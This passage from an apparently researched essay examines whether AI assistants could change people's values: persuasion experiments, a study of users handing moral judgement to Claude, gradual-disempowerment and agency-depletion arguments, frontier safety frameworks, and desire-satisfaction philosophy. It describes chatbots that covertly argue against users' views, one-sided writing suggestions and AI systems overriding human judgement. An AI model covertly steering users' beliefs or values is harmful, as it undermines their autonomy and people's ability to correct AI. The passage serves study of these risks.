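These participants had agreed to discuss politics with an AI. Most people use assistants for other things, so a company that wanted to influence them would have to do it in passing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot they built for everyday use. After 3,160 American voters had spent a month getting used to it, some spent eight weeks with a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified version. At the end, some people in the unmodified group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

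The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert arguments would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was building up.

After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the chatbot. By the end, 40 per cent still hadn't had such a conversation. But low exposure cannot fully explain the small effect. If the covert arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the average effect on the other 60 per cent was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is still much less than 0.36. A remark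 in a conversation about something else seems to persuade people far less than a sustained argument does.

In another test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot had a hidden slant in favour of social media. Those people's attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can change users' attitudes when they are already thinking about the subject.

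Writing assistants create this situation without any payment, because the user has chosen the topic. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions changed the opinions they expressed in the post and their answers to an attitude survey afterwards. A later experiment by Williams-Ceci and others, cited by Teng and colleagues, found that such assistants can shift attitudes on social issues even when people have been warned about the bias.

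### Assistants with no side to argue

The assistants in these trials had a position to promote. Dai is mainly concerned about assistants that are only trying to help, and two experiments from 2026 come closer to that case.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes living where they are. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think but never to recommend a decision. The rest read a fixed text, written by the same models, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much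 they resembled people described as having various priorities.

The researchers calculated a score by taking the weight people gave to independence, pleasure and success and subtracting the weight they gave to tradition, security and concern for others. Compared with reading the text, a conversation moved this score 0.31 to 0.43 points towards the self. The effect was similar for all three companies' models. Most of the shift came from people rating achievement and power as more important, and they did not report caring much less about others.

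The effect had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI in the same half-hour session. The results concern the values active during a particular decision, which Rahman and colleagues distinguish from a person's underlying order of priorities. That order usually changes only over years. A brief shift could still matter if somebody accepts the distant job before it wears off. But the researchers did not score which option people's advice favoured, so it is unclear whether the shift changed anyone's decision. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, and the extra time on the dilemma may explain part of the difference.

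Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied whom people want to talk to about personal matters, a preference they might care about more. Working with OpenAI, they asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some discussed assigned personal topics, some discussed assigned impersonal ones, and others talked about whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, the 981 people in the final sample said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

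| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything the user liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The group free to discuss anything most resembles everyday users. Its interest in confiding in AI rose significantly more than the impersonal group's did. Its interest in confiding in people fell, but the difference from the impersonal group was not significant.

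This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the contented population case, in which people gradually stop seeking each other's company. It is still far from that case, since about three-quarters of participants would choose a human at the end, and it is unclear whether anyone came to value human company less. In shorter experiments by the same team, people assigned to talk to an AI about an emotional experience came away thinking that AI was more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Of these people, 70.1 per cent would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those assigned to a human. They may now prefer to confide in a chatbot because they learned that it listens well, even if they want understanding and company just as much as before.

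The month-long trial has other weaknesses. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, after dropping many who missed surveys or daily tasks, so those left were willing to keep talking to a chatbot. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that they recorded what people said they would choose and did not check whom they actually turned to.

### When users ask an AI what is right

Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they make it harder to know what caused what. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude users' conversations and ratings, used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Among other things, it looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which it defines as users handing over moral judgements, and their understanding of their own values, to the AI, so that the AI's values could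 override theirs.

A small Claude model first screened out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as technical work. A larger one placed the rest on a four-step scale. At "none", the AI helps people work out what they value. At "mild", they sometimes ask for its opinion but keep their own authority. At "moderate", they regularly use it as a judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person. At "severe", they systematically hand moral judgement over to it, for example by saying they trust only its ethical guidance.

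According to Anthropic's summary of the research, roughly 1 conversation in 2,100 was severe, or about 700 in the sample, and around 1 in 210 was moderate. These figures are approximate. The classifier's ratings on a four-step scale were within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but a one-step difference can mean that a moderate case is rated severe.

In the moderate and severe cases, the AI most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these judgements and seldom argued with them. So people usually choose to let the AI judge for them and the AI goes along, which can happen even if the AI doesn't push its own values.

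This is evidence only that AI has an opportunity to change people's values. Someone who asks an AI whether they were wrong to shout at their brother may get the answer they would have reached alone. The study compares the AI's position to that of a doctor, whose great influence over a patient's decisions may or may not harm the patient, depending on how the doctor uses it. The researchers had only single conversations, so they could not compare what people valued before and after.

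They also searched for signs of actual harm, such as a user saying they regretted following the AI's advice. In the main sample, they found none for value judgements. This is weak reassurance, because the method could detect a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It would miss someone who had fully adopted the AI's values and so had no regrets.

Users' ratings have a similar limitation. The favourable ratings of potentially disempowering conversations come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Approval was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements had actually been distorted, but those signs often included expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. The ratings therefore cannot show how people feel about changes they have not noticed.

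Among the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a change in the AI, in its users, or only in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

### How to tell whether a value has changed

The studies differ in what they asked the AI to do and in what they could detect.

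| Study | The AI's role | What the researchers measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Change a moral rating | Moral judgements of particular acts | Two weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Persuade openly | Political attitudes | One month |
| Lin and colleagues | Promote a candidate | Preference between candidates | Over a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Persuade openly | Political attitudes and donations | Straight after the conversation |
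| Velez and colleagues | Persuade covertly during everyday use | Policy attitudes | End of eight weeks' use |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Suggest text favouring one side | Opinions in writing, then attitudes | Straight after writing |
| Rahman and colleagues | Help people think | Value priorities | The next task |
| Shi and colleagues | Converse daily | Stated choice of confidant, and beliefs about AI in the shorter experiments | End of 28 days' use |
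| *Who's in Charge?* | Ordinary use | Handing over of moral judgement | Within one conversation |

The strongest evidence is for deliberate persuasion. AI can change attitudes and some moral judgements within minutes, and part of the effect on political attitudes lasts at least a month. This matters for Dai's second worry, that people will use AI to change others' values, because AI is already an effective tool for influencing what people think. The evidence is less relevant to assistants that try to serve their users, since they have no target to push towards. The training experiments with simulated users suggest that developers could accidentally create such a push, but none of these trials had real people use a model trained that way.

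The small effects of covert persuasion also don't show how much ordinary assistance changes people's values. Velez and colleagues' chatbot could try to persuade people only when one particular subject came up. An assistant that made solitary entertainment a little easier every evening could make people value friendship less without ever mentioning it. Both groups in their trial also used a chatbot, so comparing them could not reveal changes caused by chatbot use in general. Everyone in the 28-day trial used ChatGPT, so neither trial could show what people would have been like without an assistant. That comparison will become harder to make as fewer people go without one.

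No study in the table shows people lastingly replacing one value with another. The only study to use a full values questionnaire found a change that faded within the session, and the changes that lasted longer could all have come from new beliefs. But none of the studies was designed to detect a slow change in values. Even a very large shift would be almost invisible over eight weeks if it took ten years.

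To detect a change in what people want, researchers would have to separate wants from beliefs. They could ask people to choose between outcomes with the facts fixed, such as whether they would spend the evening with their friends if those friends lived next door and were glad to see them. A change in the answers over several years would be better evidence than a change in how people rate chatbots. The evidence would be stronger still if people also changed how they actually spent their time, and if both changes were larger among people randomly assigned to use an assistant than among people without one.

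Even if researchers found such a change, they could show it was unwanted only if they had also asked people at the start which changes in themselves they would accept, and by what means. None of these studies included that question. The nearest substitute is the regrets in the Claude conversations.

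## What turns preference change into a catastrophe

A society's preferences can change deeply and permanently without catastrophe. For example, European gentlemen once wanted to answer insults with duels, and few people regret that their descendants do not. A change in preferences could destroy most of the value of humanity's future in two ways, which require different evidence.

One possibility is that people with the new preferences do something, or let something happen, that is bad on almost any account of value. They might give an AI system permanent control of the army and the courts because they find governing boring, or stop paying for the laboratories that monitor new diseases. A resulting epidemic would also be bad by their own new standards, so we can call it a catastrophe without deciding whether the new preferences are worse than the old ones.

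On the value route, preferences change but nothing else goes wrong. People safely get what they now want for as long as humanity lasts, so the outcome is bad only if their new preferences are the wrong standard for judging it. Ord calls this kind of bad outcome a desired dystopia.

The contented population is a pure example of the value route only if the assistants keep the water and power on forever. If they fail in the fortieth year, when nobody can repair a pump or wants to learn, the case becomes an example of the action route. The same happens if a small group seizes control of the assistants, because the population has no elections or habit of meeting that would help it resist. Giving up control permanently is a gamble that whoever is in charge will never go badly wrong, because nobody could correct them if they did. People who disagree about what makes a life good can still agree that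 this is a bad gamble.

### Reach, depth, direction and permanence

Either route needs the change to spread widely enough, go deep enough, push people the same way and last. Greaves's test, which compares a loss with the loss from extinction, gives a rough idea of how demanding this is on the value route. Let r be the share of future lives that the change affects, d the share of value that each of those lives loses, and p the chance that nobody ever reverses it. Then:

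share of value lost ≈ r × d × p

If all three are 95 per cent, the loss is 86 per cent, below the 90 per cent threshold that Greaves suggests. To reach that threshold, each would have to be about 97 per cent. At the lower threshold of 50 per cent, 80 per cent each is enough. The calculation assumes that the value of a future is the total value of the lives in it, and it ignores what people lose before a recovery. The size of d also depends on the account of value, and on some accounts it is zero.

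The number of people whose preferences change matters more for future lives than for present ones. If a tenth of humanity kept its old values, that group might win the rest back or have more descendants than they do. If the catastrophe would come through what people do with their changed preferences, far fewer people can be enough to cause it. A few leaders may be enough if they control something that nobody can take back from them.

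The depth of a preference change depends on whether it affects only a person's tastes or also their ends, the things they want for their own sake. If assistants narrowed everyone's taste in food to burgers and fries, meals would be duller, but people could still love their children and want to understand the world. Losing all interest in other people's company would be a deeper change. The most serious losses may be of curiosity and the willingness to hear an argument, because people use these to notice and correct their other mistakes. On the action route, even a shallow change can lead to catastrophe. For example, a mild dislike of paperwork could lead voters to accept a transfer of power that they cannot undo.

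Whether people's preferences change in the same direction matters, because opposite changes leave a society with most of what it had. If AI assistants made half a city care less about friendship and more about inquiry, and did the reverse to the other half, everyone would have changed deeply. But the city would still have friends and scholars, and each half could see what the other had lost.

The main difference between a catastrophe and a bad period is permanence. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, a thousand years of shallow contentment would take up 0.1 per cent of that time.

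### How a change could become permanent

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values has become very hard to revise. Widespread change produces it only if the rate at which people return to the old values falls almost to zero. Suppose that each year 10 per cent of people with the old values come to want only easy entertainment, and 1 per cent of those who have changed go back. The population settles where the two flows are equal, with about 91 per cent changed. The other 9 per cent can still argue with their neighbours and bring up their children differently.

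Opposition to the change might fall partly because objectors come to approve of it. A woman who campaigned against AI assistants in the fifth year may be happily using one by the tenth, judging the change by the standards it gave her. There is then one fewer critic, and she can also tell those who still worry that she used to worry too.

Her assistant then serves the preferences she has now. When an old friend suggests a weekly dinner, it drafts a polite refusal because it correctly predicts that she would rather stay in. In the model that Carroll and colleagues built, an assistant that learned Bob's preferences while he was a conspiracy theorist pulls him back whenever he starts to recover. Even without going that far, an assistant can make people less likely to return to their earlier preferences if it stops arranging occasions for them to rediscover what they used to enjoy.

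The company that makes the assistant sees high ratings and retrains on them. Most of the people who would have given low ratings now give high ones, and the few remaining complaints look like noise. Later models also learn from text that increasingly comes from changed people and their assistants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a small early case of a pattern that survived through training text. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes presented itself as "Sydney", a volatile and occasionally hostile character. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of other companies' models. A few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A pattern can therefore persist across models without anyone intending it, though developers found ways to suppress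 this one. The finding that repeated training on synthetic documents rarely strengthens a trait is limited comfort, because a trait can be locked in without growing stronger.

If the rate of return falls to 1 in 1,000 a year, the changed share rises to 99 per cent. Children then complete the process, because they grow up with the new preferences and never hold the old ones. Their preferences have therefore not undergone an unwanted change, and they have no earlier selves who could have objected.

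The contented population could still go back if it wished. Ord defines a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential, which makes this case difficult to classify, because a future arguably remains open as long as people could choose it. Greaves's definition gives a clearer answer. It uses expected value, so a future that people could choose but almost certainly never will counts for almost nothing.

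### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI advances gradually and no AI system plots against people. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems have also always needed human labour and thought, so they have had to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. If AI replaces people in almost every role, that need disappears and deliberate steering weakens too. For example, workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if the employer doesn't need them.

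Their most concrete evidence is that governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens than governments that tax them, and can ignore them more easily. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolutionary theory to describe culture, treating ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, while others exploit human weaknesses. Until now all of them have needed human carriers, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that create, select and pass on ideas could remove that limit, because an idea could then spread without doing people any good. These systems could also search for appealing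 ideas much faster than societies learn to resist harmful ones.

In a mild outcome, human culture thrives but no longer has much influence on the direction of culture as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but remain marginal within modern states. They do not consider this outcome obviously bad in itself, but they think it would leave people less able to correct a harmful drift. In an extreme outcome, AI systems reliably override human judgement and values, and people become passive consumers of a culture they do not understand.

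According to the paper, the state, the economy and culture may not keep each other in check, because a remedy in one can create a weakness in another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it regulates culture to protect them, it gains power over what they think. If citizens instead get more power over the state, the state becomes more vulnerable to changes in their culture. Preference change makes this last problem especially hard, because elections can remove a government that ignores what voters want but cannot correct a change in what they want.

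Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what humans want, and they acknowledge that culture shapes those wants. Taken literally, their definition implies that the contented population lives in an almost perfectly aligned society. Their case for catastrophe therefore depends mainly on the action route. People without influence might be unable to afford food, land or energy because AI-run industries outbid them. Even if living standards held up, people would have lost the power to direct resources towards their own ends.

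People could lose influence this way without any change in their preferences, even while wanting it back. A change that removed their desire to resist would make the loss easier to bring about and harder to reverse. The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, and nobody has measured the process as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, what share of widely consumed content people still create and how deep their relationships with AI have become.

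### The depletion of agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that the danger comes from helpfulness itself, because assistants aligned with people's intentions will tend to reduce human agency. They define agency as people's future ability to choose among several valuable goals and to achieve the ones they choose.

They give three reasons. First, people judge an AI's suggestions by whether they seem acceptable, and may not notice that they are losing control because they can still feel fully in control. Second, agency is hard to measure, and a system that isn't instructed to protect it probably won't. Third, simple wants are easier to predict and satisfy than complicated ones, so a system that optimizes for approval gets more of it by simplifying what people want. The third reason is similar to Nora Ammann's argument about narrowing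 tastes, and Micah Carroll's reply that a system can score well without making people predictable applies here too.

Mitelut and colleagues propose measuring agency directly. Let f(g) be the value of a goal g to a person's long-term well-being, taking into account how able they are to achieve it. Their agency F is the sum over all the goals open to them:

F = Σ f(gᵢ)

Suppose friendship is worth 4 to someone, inquiry 3 and entertainment 3, so F is 10. An assistant then makes entertainment much better and the other two much harder to pursue, so that friendship and inquiry fall to 1 each and entertainment rises to 10. F has risen to 12, although two of the three goals have lost most of their value. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues take each goal whose value has fallen and multiply its new value by a penalty weight, ζ. If ζ is −2, the score is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6, down from the original 10,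 so the change counts as a loss. They propose that the AI maximise this score together with the user's approval.

The formula can score losing a goal completely as better than nearly losing it, because the weight multiplies what remains of the goal, and a goal that has disappeared adds zero whatever its weight. If friendship and inquiry vanished altogether, the score would be 10, compared with 6 if they nearly vanished. A penalty on the size of the drop would fit the purpose better.

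Their simulations show how a weak influence could have a large effect. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. In one version, random outside influences push the value of each option up or down for 10,000 steps, and the person still chooses all four about equally often. In the next, an AI recommends whichever option it expects the person to value most, and each recommendation raises that option's value by only 1/200 the size of the random influences. The person ends up choosing a single option. An AI that knows only the person's original values does less damage but still removes options. A fixed limit on how far the AI can shift any value largely prevents the loss.

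Part of the explanation is that random pushes mostly cancel out, while nudges in a constant direction add up. After 10,000 random pushes of size 1, a value is typically about √10,000, or 100, from its starting point. The same number of nudges of 0.005 in one direction moves it by 50. A force 200 times weaker at each step therefore has half the effect by the end. The AI's nudges also go to whichever option is already ahead.

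Mitelut and colleagues built the nudge into their model, so the simulations do not show that real assistants have this effect. In the simulations, the person's total reward was much higher with the AI than without it. Mitelut and colleagues call this kind of result catastrophic for humanity's future, but someone who measures a life by how far it satisfies the person's current wants could call it a success. The simulations therefore illustrate the value route but cannot settle whether the outcome is bad.

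One reader of an online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that wanting good options is a typical human value, so an AI that learned human values properly would preserve agency without a separate rule. The reply was that agency needs special priority because human values are flexible, and ordinary optimisation would trade it away. The objection works if the AI keeps to the values people had at the start, but not if it keeps updating as their values change, because it will then protect their freedom only as long as they care about it.

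Another objection is that it is normal to give up some freedom for safety, as people do whenever they accept laws. Mitelut and colleagues largely agree, but they ask who would have the authority to agree to this on everyone's behalf, and whether handing nearly all agency to a technology with no clear upper limit could ever be safe.

### Would it happen, and when?

Values have always drifted. Empires, churches and advertisers have all tried to steer them, and none has fixed humanity's values for good. This history is evidence against easy lock-in, and it weakens the contrast in the simulations between random human influences and a steady artificial one. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that every earlier influence depended on human carriers, who could rebel or die out. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the pressures that once eliminated harmful cultures have weakened,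 so cultural drift could eventually cause catastrophic harm, though not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Even so, preventing all drift would be undesirable, since it would also prevent changes for the better.

A second doubt is whether AI could change people's preferences so easily. Parents know far more than a five-year-old and control nearly everything in the child's life, yet they often fail to change what the child wants. Children's wants are stubborn and owe a good deal to temperament. So even if advanced AI would be to humanity as parents are to a five-year-old, it doesn't follow, as some people infer, that the AI could reshape our preferences at will.

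The comparison with parents is less reassuring than it looks. Children who resist their parents often copy their friends, and an assistant that chats, jokes and sympathises all day may influence people more as a friend does. An AI system could also test a method on a million other people first, which parents cannot do with children. The objection is strongest on basic drives. Mitelut and colleagues accept that hunger and perhaps the need for company are hard to remove, but they expect AI to change more flexible goals first and to meet the need for company in some minimal form. The contented population would fit that description, because its members keep all their drives and lose only their more demanding aims.

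Rival assistants might also pull people in different directions. This seems a good defence against locking in one political opinion, since each party can have its own persuasive AI. It works less well when companies all compete for users' time and approval, because each then has a reason to make life easy and pleasant, whatever its politics. Rahman and colleagues tested models from three companies, and all of them shifted people's priorities the same way, though only briefly. Competition would help more if some companies sold assistants that protected their users' long-term aims, but people would have to choose such an assistant while they still cared about those aims.

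According to the objection about timing, sufficiently advanced technology could change almost anyone's preferences, but too late to matter much. By then, either AI or something else will already have destroyed humanity's prospects, or people will have made the world secure enough to deal with the problem without urgency. This is a reasonable argument for working first on dangers that could arrive sooner, but it applies mainly to overwhelming persuasion. On the action route, a modest shift in how willing people are to hand over power could matter during the dangerous period, and the persuasion experiments show that AI can already produce modest shifts in attitudes. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a leap in capability either. And a world that had survived every other danger would not yet be secure if value lock-in remained possible.

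### How regulators and developers treat the risk

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats large-scale manipulation as a severe risk. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety rules cover only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that they would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow these rules must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

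The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The chapter sets no numerical threshold, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The features it lists as making a risk more serious include wide reach and damage that is hard or impossible to reverse, which are two of the conditions for a catastrophe through preference change. But the definition does not mention what people want, only their behaviour and beliefs, and "strategic" suggests that somebody intends the distortion. Companies must also look for other risks to society as a whole and could consider an unplanned change in values among these, though no rule specifically requires them to.

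According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of companies that signed the code has discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios for testing.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit test among the big developers. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, so that one could reasonably expect severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind describes the level as exploratory and places it under misuse, which means harm by people who exploit a model. An assistant that gradually changed its users' values while trying to help them would fall outside that category. Google DeepMind also advises against costly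 extra security for such models, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning is sensible for a propaganda campaign, which opponents can expose, but less reassuring for value lock-in, where a slow change is harder to notice and gradually leaves fewer people who would resist it.

Google DeepMind (2026) tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, in experiments that measure people's attitudes and behaviour after a model has tried to steer them, and compares the results with a baseline without AI.

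In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its response to the most serious risks. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. One researcher told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Another found it reasonable, because manipulation is harder to define and to test for before release than a risk such as help with a biological weapon.

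OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The framework sets capability levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can best handle by monitoring models after release. Severe harm in the framework includes an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but the value route need not involve any such incident.

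Anthropic also assesses harmful manipulation under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not manipulation.

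## If value lies in satisfied preferences

If value lies in satisfied preferences, whether the contented population's world is a catastrophe depends on whether their old preferences count, their new ones, or both. Everyone there gets what they now want, so if only the new preferences count, their world might look like a success by definition. Defenders of the preference-satisfaction account disagree about which preferences count.

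Most philosophers who hold this view write about desires rather than preferences. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Chris Heathwood sets out the simplest version, in which frustrated desires count against a life and stronger desires matter more. A desire counts as satisfied when the thing desired happens, even if the person never finds out.

### Satisfying desires and making satisfied desires

John Rawls objected in 1982 that people who lived by such a theory would be "bare persons". They would give up any conviction, friendship or loyalty as soon as they expected a different one to bring more satisfaction overall.

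Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, replied that this follows only if the aim is to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry thought it more plausible that what is good for people is getting the things they already want. He illustrated this with a film in which an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success. The Devil puts him in the body of a rock star, while someone else takes over his old life, including his house and his wife. The songwriter complains, and Barry thought the complaint was justified, because the songwriter had wanted his own life to stay the same except that his songs would be hits.

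The aim that Rawls attacked belongs to the proactive view, and Barry's alternative is the reactive view. Barry modelled the contrast on a dispute about population, in which some philosophers favour making existing people happy but are neutral about creating additional happy people. Likewise, someone who takes the reactive view favours satisfying existing desires but sees no benefit in creating new ones just to satisfy them.

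Some everyday cases support the proactive view. If you introduce a friend to a dish they come to love, you seem to have done them a favour, though they had never wanted it. A person who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something, even if they get the little they want. The proactive view also explains why death is bad for a newborn baby, who has no desires about the coming decades but would have formed and satisfied many.

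On the other side, a desire seems to call for a change in the world, whereas a belief should change to match the world. Someone who swaps their desires for ones the world already satisfies seems to be cheating. Desire theories also attract people partly because they let each person's own concerns decide what is good for that person. The proactive view gives this up by treating satisfied desires as something to accumulate, whether or not the person wants more of them, much as a hedonist treats pleasure.

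Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that in some cases it seems morally right to aim at satisfaction by changing someone's desires rather than by giving them what they already want.

### The drug, the tree and the new hobby

In Derek Parfit's best-known case against the proactive view, he offers to improve your life by making you addicted to a drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and you will have enough of the drug to satisfy that desire at once. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful and has no other effects. You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret becoming one, but these desires are weaker than the ones you will satisfy each morning. If satisfied desires simply add up, the drug makes your life better, which Parfit found implausible.

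In an example from Christoph Fehige, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. She now has one more satisfied desire, but it is hard to see how this has done her any good.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, defends the proactive view by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to pursue, while in the other sense they want only what genuinely appeals to them. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, without caring about the sound or anything else that might follow. He wants the radios on only in the behavioural sense, and turning them on does him no good. If the drug doesn't appeal to Parfit's addict, taking it does the addict no good either. If it does appeal, Heathwood accepts that the injections are a benefit.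 Parfit's case leaves out the damage that real addiction does to people's health, work and relationships, so it is more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby.

This distinction could matter for AI assistants. On Heathwood's theory, people who keep asking for one more episode without enjoying it gain nothing. But the contented population likes its stories and games, so it does benefit from them. Some of the desires it has lost may have been merely behavioural. In one of Heathwood's examples, you leave the last slice of pizza to a friend because that seems right, although only eating it yourself appeals to you. You get the outcome you chose, but it does not benefit you. Some people in the old world may have run for local office only out of duty, without finding it appealing. On this theory, their success did not benefit them, so they lose nothing when they stop.

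Fehige's tree is harder for the proactive view to explain away. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich 2023) discusses desires that are already satisfied when a person forms them, such as an adult's desire to live past the age of five. People do have such desires. At school, Hemmerich hoped that a beautiful equation a friend had mentioned was true, and still wants it to be true after learning about the proof. On the proactive view, every such desire makes a person better off. An assistant could therefore improve its users' lives by teaching them to want one and one to make two, without doing anything else for them. Heathwood could insist that the fact must genuinely appeal to them, but an assistant that was good at changing people could make it appeal to them.

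Parfit's own solution was to count only "global" desires, which concern a person's life, or a large part of it, as a whole. Most people would rather live without the injections, even though they would want one each morning. This works for the drug case because the addict goes on regretting the addiction. It does not settle the case of the contented population, whose members would have preferred the old kind of life before the change and prefer the new kind after it.

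### Scoring one life

Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to follow. Mira, a member of the contented population, has ten equally strong desires before the change. They include seeing her friends every week, winning a seat on the council, solving a geometry problem, and having clean water in the town. She gains one point for each desire that is fulfilled and loses one for each that is frustrated.

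If Mira never changes, she gets 6 of the 10 things she wants and scores 6 − 4 = +2. If she changes, she has 8 new desires, all for easy entertainment, and satisfies every one. The assistants also keep the water clean, which happens to satisfy one of her old desires, although she no longer thinks about it.

| Desires that count | Mira unchanged | Mira changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she holds in each outcome | +2 | +8 | Gain |
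| Only the old ten | +2 | −8 | Loss |
| Old and new | +2 | 0 | Loss |
| Old and new, if she gains 20 new desires | +2 | +12 | Gain |

The first row gives the proactive view's verdict, and the second gives the one that someone who takes the reactive view would probably want. In the last two rows, the old desires still count, but enough new ones can outweigh them. The change becomes a gain once Mira has more than ten new desires, all of them satisfied.

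The result also depends on how one adds up the desires. Hemmerich sets out four rules for doing so. When all desires are equally strong, the rules depend only on the number satisfied, s, and the number frustrated, f. The table above uses one of these rules, differentialism.

| Rule | Formula | Unchanged | Changed, new desires only | Changed, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | s | 6 | 8 | 9 |
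| Proportionalism | s ÷ (s + f) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Differentialism | s − f | +2 | +8 | 0 |
| Antifrustrationism | −f | −4 | 0 | −9 |

If only the desires Mira has at the time count, the change is a gain under all four rules. If her old desires count as well, it is a loss under every rule except totalism, which subtracts nothing for frustrated desires. Proportionalism's high rating of the new life should carry little weight. Hemmerich describes a depressed woman, Anna, whose only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day. She satisfies it, so proportionalism implies that she is as well off as anyone could be.

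Even on the proactive view, the change could be a loss compared with what Mira might have had. Her old life scored +2 because she often failed to get what she wanted. If assistants had helped her find time for her friends and make progress with her geometry, she might have got all ten things and scored +10. Her new life, at +8, would fall short of that by a fifth. That is far from a catastrophe, but the gap could be much wider. If people could learn to want 100 things equally strongly and get them all, a population that permanently wanted and got only 8 would have lost 92 per cent of what it could have had, which is more than the stricter threshold Greaves suggests for an existential catastrophe.

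On the proactive view, the contented population could be a catastrophe because these people want too few things. An assistant could fix that by giving them a hundred kinds of entertainment to crave, but this would not satisfy someone who thinks these people should still care about their friends.

### Leaving the new desires out

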